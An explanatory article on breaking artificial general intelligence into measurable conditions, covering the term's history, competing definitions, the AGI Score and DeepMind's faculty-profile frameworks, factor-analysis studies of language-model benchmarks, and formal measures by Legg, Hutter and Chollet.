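# Breaking artificial general intelligence into measurable conditions

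## What AGI refers to and why it is broken into conditions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system as broadly capable as a human being. People usually contrast it with narrow systems such as chess programs, which can beat every living player but do nothing else. They disagree about which humans to compare it with, which capabilities count, and whether to include physical work. No single test detects AGI, so researchers, forecasters and companies tend to replace the broad claim that a system is AGI with several narrower claims they can check separately. This is called decomposition, and each requirement, such as a minimum score on a named test, is called a condition.

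Two announcements from September 2026 show why a bare claim of AGI is hard to evaluate. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also left it to readers "to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified. Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a week after Astra's release.

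So nobody can show whether Brockman and Huang were right. Two people could agree on every score Astra has received and still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI has at times described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked what this description leaves open, including which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and using what tools. Breaking AGI into conditions more or less means answering those questions before anyone looks at the results.

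### Where the term came from

The earliest known use is in a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an uncontrollable arms race, and needed a name for the kind of AI that could run a military economy by itself. Mark Gubrud's "advanced artificial general intelligence" meant systems able to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and to draw on general knowledge in their reasoning. They would be of use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that had until then required a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. They had to be able to replace people, and Gubrud listed some of the jobs: running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data, planning a battle. (Later quotations sometimes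 drop the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition sound a good deal more abstract than it was.)

Hardly anyone in AI noticed, and the term had to be invented a second time. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that too provocative and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg is now at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal on how to measure AGI that dates the coinage to 2001. The two accounts also date the book differently, to 2005 and 2007.

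Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt the field had narrowed to single tasks, with the chess machine Deep Blue as the main example, and wanted a name for the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term "AGI" as a put-down of everybody else's research.

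Goertzel liked the term "well enough" but had doubts about all three words in it. "Artificial" suggests a mere tool. "General" is awkward because every real system is better at some problems than at others. "Intelligence" has many definitions, and a paper Legg co-wrote collects more than 70 of them. The phrase "general intelligence" deliberately recalls the g factor in psychology, the common element that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But many cognitive scientists reject that inference. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. If Gopnik is right, a list of conditions is better read as a summary of separate abilities, because there is no single hidden quantity for it to detect.

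### Definitions that pick out different systems

Goertzel and Pennachin's book described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. In its charter, OpenAI instead uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

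Goertzel and Pennachin's definition emphasizes learning, while OpenAI's concerns output and does not specify how a system acquired its skills. A system that did most of today's paid work with skills fixed in training, and did badly at anything new, might meet the charter's definition but not the book's. A quick learner that had not yet learned any trade would meet only the book's. Gubrud's definition is closer to the charter's, but it covers factories and cockpits as well as offices.

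Definitions of AGI have since mostly dropped physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could, among other things, "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that AGI would arrive when a machine could walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots stayed clumsy, and Mitchell describes how common definitions then narrowed to mental tasks, and eventually to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

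Because the term is defined so loosely, the date of AGI's arrival depends heavily on whose definition one uses. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, though by others it still has not. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the early language models were already general, since people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even if they did some of them badly. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Breadth and level of ability are therefore separate dimensions, and a definition that leaves either one unspecified will include systems that its author would have excluded. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different criterion, which is that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

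### What the conditions are for

People break AGI into conditions for four rather different reasons, and the reason affects what a good list looks like.

One reason to break AGI into conditions is to settle whether a claim that a system has reached it is true. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on ten varied tasks and specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Anyone who disputes how a system did on that list has to name a task, and others can then check the system's performance on it.

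Forecasts need conditions even more, because the argument over whether they came true takes place years after they were made. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank have both predicted AGI by 2030. Brockman's view implies that this prediction has already come true. The critics whom Information Age interviewed think it has not, and the two sides could still disagree in 2030. Nobody can score a forecast of an event that can be announced twice in one year, as Huang did with AGI. He first made the claim in March 2026, on the strength of a popular AI agent, OpenClaw, and made it again in September.

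A developer may only want to find a system's weaknesses, not decide whether it is AGI. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on tasks covering ten mental faculties, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people, and plotting where the system falls among them on each faculty. They expect that a system below the human median on even one faculty would struggle in at least some real situations. The developer therefore needs the separate results, because a combined score would not show where the system is weak.

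The remaining use is in contracts and rules that require something to happen once a system crosses a threshold. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as such a trigger. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A company can use a vague term to describe its mission, but it is harder to see how lawyers or regulators could apply one. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI in circulation.

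Narrower triggers can change what people do without requiring them to decide whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's safety rules contain a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a human guiding each step. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it judged that the model might cross that threshold.

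A list of conditions written for one of these purposes can be a poor fit for another. Someone writing a safety trigger may prefer one that fires a little early, whereas a forecaster wants a question that different people will resolve the same way, even if it is somewhat crude.

### The procedure on a small example

The steps are easier to see on a claim smaller than AGI. Suppose a company says that its system "can do an accountant's job". (The example and all its numbers are invented.)

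Competence at accounting is a construct, a property that nobody observes directly and that a test can measure only through its effects. To test the claim that a system has this competence, someone has to write an operationalization, a rule stating which observations would count as the system having it.

The rule starts with a choice of unit, meaning the kind of achievement to count. Proposals for AGI mostly use one of these:

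- Mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention, which Burnell and colleagues take from research on human cognition.
- Learning efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to pick up a new skill; the ARC Prize Foundation aims at this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions.
- Work, the unit in OpenAI's charter, where what counts is the finished job.

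All three apply to the accountant too. An examiner could test the system's numerical reasoning, give it an unfamiliar tax code and see how many worked examples it needs, or give it a client's files and inspect the return. Suppose the examiner chooses to test work and lists four conditions, each with a score out of 100. Fifty practising accountants do the same tasks in the same circumstances. These accountants and their measured performance are the human baseline.

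| Condition | Median accountant | System |
|---|---|---|
| Match a ledger to bank statements | 90 | 99 |
| Prepare a small firm's tax return | 85 | 97 |
| Find errors planted in a set of accounts | 70 | 85 |
| Advise a client who wants to hide income | 80 | 55 |

Finding planted errors is a proxy, an easily measured task that stands in for a capability that is hard to measure. The examiner wants to know whether the system notices real mistakes and fraud, but those turn up rarely, and sometimes nobody finds them for years.

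The examiner then sets a threshold, the level at which a condition counts as met. If the threshold is the median accountant's score, the system meets three conditions and misses the last. If the baseline group were first-year trainees, with lower scores on every condition and a median of, say, 50 on the awkward client, the system would meet all four. If the threshold were the best accountant's score, the system might meet none.

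The examiner then has to combine the results using an aggregation rule, which turns them into one score or verdict. If the rule requires every condition to hold, the verdict is that the system cannot do an accountant's job. If the rule compares averages, the verdict is that it can, because the system averages 84 and the accountants average 81.25. The system also passes if the rule requires three conditions out of four, which is the same sort of rule as Marcus and Brundage's eight out of ten. The measurements are the same in all three cases. Most firms would presumably choose the strict rule here, since flawless ledgers do not make up for helping a client commit tax fraud, but that choice is a judgment about accounting that testing cannot provide.

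The last step is to judge whether the result supports the original claim, which requires knowing exactly what was tested. A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its memory, its tools and the format of its inputs and outputs. The harness can greatly affect the score. The AGI Society notes that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues admit that counting the harness's contribution as intelligence is a bit like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator, but they still recommend testing the system as a whole. Doing so seems harmless enough for the accountant, because human accountants also have spreadsheets and last year's files. It is less obvious what the fair equivalent would be in a test of general intelligence.

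The judge also has to consider construct validity, the degree to which the scores reflect competence at accounting. If the test files, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data, a 97 on the tax return may reflect little more than recall. Mitchell makes the related point that a machine with a given score on the bar exam, or another test meant for people, will not necessarily be able to do what a human with that score can do. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. An accountant might object that half the job is chasing clients for missing receipts, which none of the four conditions covers. The company can then add a fifth condition and run the test again, or explain why chasing receipts shouldn't count.

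## Conditions based on human mental abilities

If a test of accounting leaves out a task such as chasing receipts, an accountant can object that it is incomplete. That objection is harder to answer for a test of AGI. Accountants can say what their work includes because a job has fairly clear limits, but being as broadly capable as a human has none, and anyone who tries to list the abilities involved will probably forget some. Psychologists have worked on much the same problem for over a century, to learn which abilities make up human intelligence. Two of the most detailed proposals for measuring AGI start from their findings.

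### How psychologists arrived at a list

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is based on this tendency. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly.

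To get from correlations to abilities, psychologists use factor analysis, which treats the scores on many tests as the product of a few unobserved quantities called factors. An Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic model as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

For one person, *x* is the list of test scores, *f* is the person's level on each factor, and *e* is whatever is specific to each test, including luck. *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. Only *x* is observable. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the test scores.

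If a single factor accounted for the correlations among four tests, two verbal and two spatial, and each test had a loading of 0.7, every pair would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 (the numbers in this example are invented). If instead the two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, the two spatial tests do too, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.4, no single factor can reproduce the pattern, so the analyst needs a verbal factor and a spatial factor. These two factors correlate at about 0.57, and a general factor above them can account for that correlation. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains. When people take a broad set of tests, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variation.

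Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges the results of many such analyses in three layers. The top layer is the general factor. The middle layer has about 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, visual processing and processing speed. Each broad ability divides into narrow ones that are specific enough to write test items for, such as memory span, the ability to repeat a short sequence of digits or words. A skeptic like Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists, can reject the top layer and still find the lower two useful.

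Factor analysis works on differences between people. Almost every healthy adult can say what they did yesterday, so an easy test of that ability would produce no factor, no matter how much daily life depends on it.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a set of conditions. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individual patients have followed CHC theory since the early 2000s, so the paper could borrow kinds of test from them as well as the list of abilities from the theory.

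They settled on ten domains, each worth 10% of what they call an AGI Score. A system with 100% is an AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing and proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
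| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, judging what others believe, adapting to changed rules | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and altering text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
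| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 come from handling images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 in this table could not do. Most of the rest come from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing.

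Each domain's ten points are split among narrower abilities, and many of the narrowest are worth a single point. In long-term memory storage, four points go to associative memory (linking unrelated things, such as a face and a name), three to meaningful memory (the gist of stories and events) and three to verbatim memory (exact wording, sets and layouts). Within meaningful memory, one point each goes to recalling a story, a movie and the circumstances of earlier conversations.

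For the story point, a tester gives the system a new 3,000-word short story with several characters and interlocking plots. After the system has gone through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, with internet search and other outside tools switched off, and asks about the main events, the characters' motives and the central conflict. If the answers are good enough, the system earns the point, which counts as 1% of the way to AGI. Other items in the domain are more like office work, such as remembering after a week's worth of experiences that a user wants the Oxford comma, or encrypting a message with a cipher the user taught it earlier.

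The question has to come in a new session because a language model can reread anything in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. A question in the same session would test only working memory.

Some items define a pass much more strictly than others. The story item has no pass mark, so the tester decides. To pass an item on recalling a set of 10 to 20 words, a system must name at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers must be right. Other items use existing benchmarks. A system gets both points for deduction if it reaches the human level of 86% on a logic test called LogiQA 2.0. The induction items use Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are grids of patterns with one piece missing. A system gets no points if it scores below the human median, one point if it scores between the median and the 90th percentile, and two if it scores higher. It can earn up to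 two points for puzzles in words and another two for puzzles in pictures.

The definition is therefore a specification that anyone can apply by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. Graders can replace questions that have leaked into training data, but their scores are hard to compare with one another. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table therefore predates the models that Brockman and Huang made claims about in September, and some of the gaps it shows have probably narrowed.

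The zero for memory storage is the most striking entry, because the models seem to remember things in use. Developers get this effect by feeding earlier material back into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call that a "capability contortion", in which strength in one domain compensates for weakness in another. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They would count a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience as a real solution. Their ban on outside tools doesn't settle how to grade the many products that keep a file of notes about each user. Graders could award points if they regard the file as part of the system, but not if they regard it as a tool.

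In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary research and engineering to close nearly all of the remaining gaps between AI and human abilities. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They were less optimistic about video, because the best models did only slightly better than chance on a test that asks whether a filmed scene is physically possible, but they did not expect progress there to need a new idea. They expected only memory storage to need a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

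Adam Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with no memory storage cannot score above 90%, so his forecast is largely about memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave movement, touch and economic value out of their definition, though other definitions include them. They exclude movement and touch because they want to measure a mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Their list therefore omits Gubrud's requirement that a system be able to run a mine or a factory. They treat a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people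 as a separate milestone, which they call "Replacement AI".

They weight the ten domains equally because they do not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, skill at unfamiliar puzzles strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more than 10%, but they doubt that this holds for AI. Other weights would be just as possible, as would a rule that does not add the domains up. The authors also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate results with it.

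### Ten faculties and no total

Google DeepMind's framework also has ten parts, but a different set. Burnell and colleagues drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models, and relied less on correlations between tests than CHC theory does. Eight of their faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech, movements or computer commands), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, holding back habitual responses, switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several basic faculties at once. To solve a problem, for instance, a system has to understand it, retrieve relevant knowledge, set sub-goals, plan and carry out the plan.

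The faculties describe what a system can do, not how it does it. Memory, for example, is the ability to keep track of information over time. Burnell and colleagues don't divide it into short-term and long-term stores, because these are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI may not share. They also count built-in tools as part of the system, so a product that keeps notes about its users could do well on memory here but still get a zero for storage from a strict grader of the AGI Score.

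The procedure has three stages: test the system, test people on the same tasks, and compare the two on each faculty. The framework requires each task to isolate a particular ability, so that a failure points to its cause. The questions should be private, and an independent third party should check the questions and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, since AI systems can fail at such tasks, and others should be at the limit of human ability.

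Each faculty also needs tasks in several formats, because the format alone can change the result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested models on Raven's puzzles in text form. When the models had to write out the answer instead of choosing among eight options, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5%. The format therefore changed which model appeared to reason better.

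The people in the comparison must have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. The resulting cognitive profile shows what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They also ask for a margin of uncertainty around each result, partly because the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

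All the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. To profile a real one, testers would need good tests for every faculty, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. Google tried to fill the gaps with a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, which Burnell and colleagues announced in March 2026. Entrants had a month to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. The prizes totaled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000. The organizers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

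The two lists overlap more than their headings suggest, but each has things that the other lacks.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A domain | Part of memory |
| Reading, writing, mathematics | Two domains | Spread over perception, generation, reasoning and problem solving |
| Working memory | A domain | Part of executive functions |
| Learning and long-term memory | Two domains, storage and retrieval | Two faculties, learning and memory |
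| Attention | No domain | A faculty |
| Metacognition | No domain | A faculty |
| Social ability | Two points for judging what others believe, and parts of other items | A composite faculty, with negotiation, persuasion and deception |
| Movement | Excluded | Part of generation |
| Speed | A domain | Measured separately |

Metacognition is probably the most important of these differences in practice, since a system that cannot detect when it is likely to be wrong is hard to trust. The closest measure in the AGI Score is the four points for not making up facts, because a model can avoid inventing an answer only if it can detect that it does not have one. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters (a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time), but they point out that it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking.

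One proposal ends in a score and the other in a profile partly because they serve different purposes. A definition needs a threshold for when AGI has arrived, and a total of 100% provides one, but a developer looking for weaknesses has little use for a total. The proposals also use different units. A point in the AGI Score stands for a pass on some item, and there is no natural way to equate a pass in calculus with one in musical judgment, so the score needs chosen weights. A percentile means the same thing for every faculty, so a reader can require the median on all ten without weighing them against each other. But someone still has to combine many tasks into one result for each faculty, such as attention or reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. They mention simple aggregation and item response theory, a family of statistical models that can allow for how hard each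 question is.

### Whether the same abilities separate in AI

Both lists come from research on people, as does the practice of treating a test result as a sign of a broader ability. A person who can repeat a long string of digits will probably do well at other tasks that require holding things in mind, because those scores are correlated in people. Abilities in AI systems may divide differently. If so, a list from psychology might separate abilities that always improve together in AI, which would only make some conditions redundant. It might also treat two separate AI abilities as one, so a system could pass a test that covers only one of them, and nobody would notice that it lacked the other.

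Researchers can treat language models as test-takers and run a factor analysis on their benchmark scores. Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on DeepMind's framework, first tried this with Hao and colleagues in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores. They interpreted these factors as comprehension (33%), plain next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%).

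The best evidence that the factors are separate is that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at next-word prediction (−0.50), so the same training may improve one ability and damage another. However, next-word prediction is not one of the abilities in CHC theory. The statistical fit was also poor, with an index of 0.70 where 0.90 is the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues had expected this with so few models. They repeated the analysis with a method that works better for small samples and again found three factors with the same interpretations.

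Ilić and Gignac tested whether the CHC structure holds for AI. They chose 12 tests to represent four of its broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. They started with 3,862 AI models on a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. The human structure, with four factors below a general one, did not fit the results, and the calculation produced negative variances, which are impossible. A structure with a general factor behind all 12 tests and one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge did fit. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, far higher than in people.

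This is only weak evidence that AI abilities are less separate than human ones, because the tests were not well suited to showing separation. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a single collection of exam questions. High school history exams represented reading, and exams in subjects such as law, medicine and marketing represented knowledge, so it is not very surprising that reading and knowledge merged. Ilić and Gignac note that they had no spatial tests. They also note that long tests taken by machines that never get tired produce unusually consistent scores, which raises the correlations. They call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence", partly because the models may have acquired expertise without much capacity to solve new problems.

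Later studies have found different numbers of factors. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained 75% of the variation across eight Danish-language tests. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), however, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They labeled these factors as skills such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

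Testing a wider range of tasks can reveal more factors, which may explain some of the disagreement. The method also explains some of it. Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to cover 85% of the variation and assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them. They say that eight factors balance statistical support with ease of interpretation, and they do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

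Researchers also disagree about what a large general factor in AI means. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a general factor will appear whether or not the models have anything like general intelligence, and people have nothing that corresponds to the number of parameters. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared. This statistical model also fitted the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis did.

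In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so size accounts for only about 29% of the variation in it. The quality and amount of training data presumably account for part of the rest, but a developer with a large budget can buy more and better data too, so the general factor may still largely reflect which developers had the most resources. If so, it is a weak reason to drop conditions from a list, because a new design or training method could easily improve some abilities without the others.

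None of these studies could have detected the memory gap either. Factor analysis relies on differences between test-takers, and models don't differ in an ability that they all lack. One factor can explain three quarters of the variation across ten benchmarks even when all the models share a serious weakness that those benchmarks don't measure.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this sort with tests that neuropsychologists use on people. They gave ten models Raven's puzzles, a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes. In the box game, 11 people who had to remember their own moves averaged 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures. People scored about 0.98 across all versions when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was evidently the difficult part. The models always had the full record,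 but several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score with pictures rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the pictures came with a text description that added no new information.

Raven's puzzles showed a similar split. Psychologists regard fluid reasoning as the same ability whether a puzzle uses words or pictures, but the models did better with text. Khoja and Hiscott also report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when the puzzles were described in words. A model may therefore be able to reason through a puzzle but not interpret the picture, and its reasoning score would then depend on which version the tester chose. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test built on visual patterns. The second figure rests on only six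 models, but it suggests that the general factor looks so dominant partly because most benchmarks consist of text.

The mismatch between models and people may be shrinking. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the tests were hard for people with which were hard for ten models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched the human pattern about as closely as one person's matches another's. For the other eight, the pattern was unrelated or negatively related to the human one.

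Both frameworks make some allowance for this. Hendrycks and colleagues score working memory separately for text, sound and images, and they treat Raven's puzzles only as a measure of inductive reasoning, not as a strong sign of overall intelligence. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to AI, and they are certain that AI will develop abilities that do not fit their list. Current models already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no person can do, so Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page.

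Tests based on lists of human abilities are easier to interpret when a system fails than when it passes. A system that cannot retell a story after two days lacks something that people have, however its other abilities correlate. But inferring a broad ability from a pass on one item relies on correlations found in people, which may not hold for the system. It is also unclear how much each ability matters when a system is put to practical use. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with little social understanding to struggle with complicated social situations, but they say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

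## Conditions based on learning new skills

Tests based on a list of human abilities measure what a system can do at the time of the test, which may depend on what its training happened to include. Another line of research instead tries to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. A good enough learner could acquire any abilities missing from a list, so researchers would not need to write a complete one.

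### A score over every environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, also tried to define machine intelligence mathematically. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and reduced them to an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The agent is π, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons, and μ is an environment. At each step the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out from the rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

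There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, *K*(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe has 1/1,024 the weight of one that takes 10.

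Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that guess this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition but welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions.

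The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue would be nearly perfect at chess, but the formula gives chess little weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue would fail at almost everything else, including trivially easy tasks. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after each observation would score higher.

However, nobody can calculate Υ. To find *K* for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run for so long that it is unclear whether they will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Program length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter therefore offered a definition rather than a test, though they suggested approximating it by running an agent in a random sample of environments. In *An Approximation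 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) took up this problem, which they call "not straightforward" because an estimate reaches the true value only in the limit.

This scale has no reference point for human performance. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, and they thought some learning algorithms might score higher, because much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses. The lack of a human reference point may be fine for a general theory of machine intelligence, but it makes Υ an awkward condition for AGI, which most people define by comparison with humans.

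### Charging for knowledge and practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) rejected the universal scale. He argued that human intelligence is itself specialized, and that researchers can currently measure intelligence meaningfully only on tasks that matter to humans. He also objected to measuring skill alone. A developer can use hand-written rules or enough training data to give a system high skill at almost any fixed task, yet the system may still fail at a task nobody prepared it for. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term that penalizes such preparation, so an agent with the answers built in still collects the rewards.

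Chollet's measure makes the agent pay for those answers. In slightly simplified notation it is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, meaning a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only successful curricula, so a system that learns the task half the time loses about half the credit.

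The main idea is in the fraction. All three of its terms are relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- *P*, the system's priors, is the share of that program's information that the system contains before training.
- *E*, its experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training.
- *GD*, the generalization difficulty, is the share still missing after one combines the system's starting state with the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

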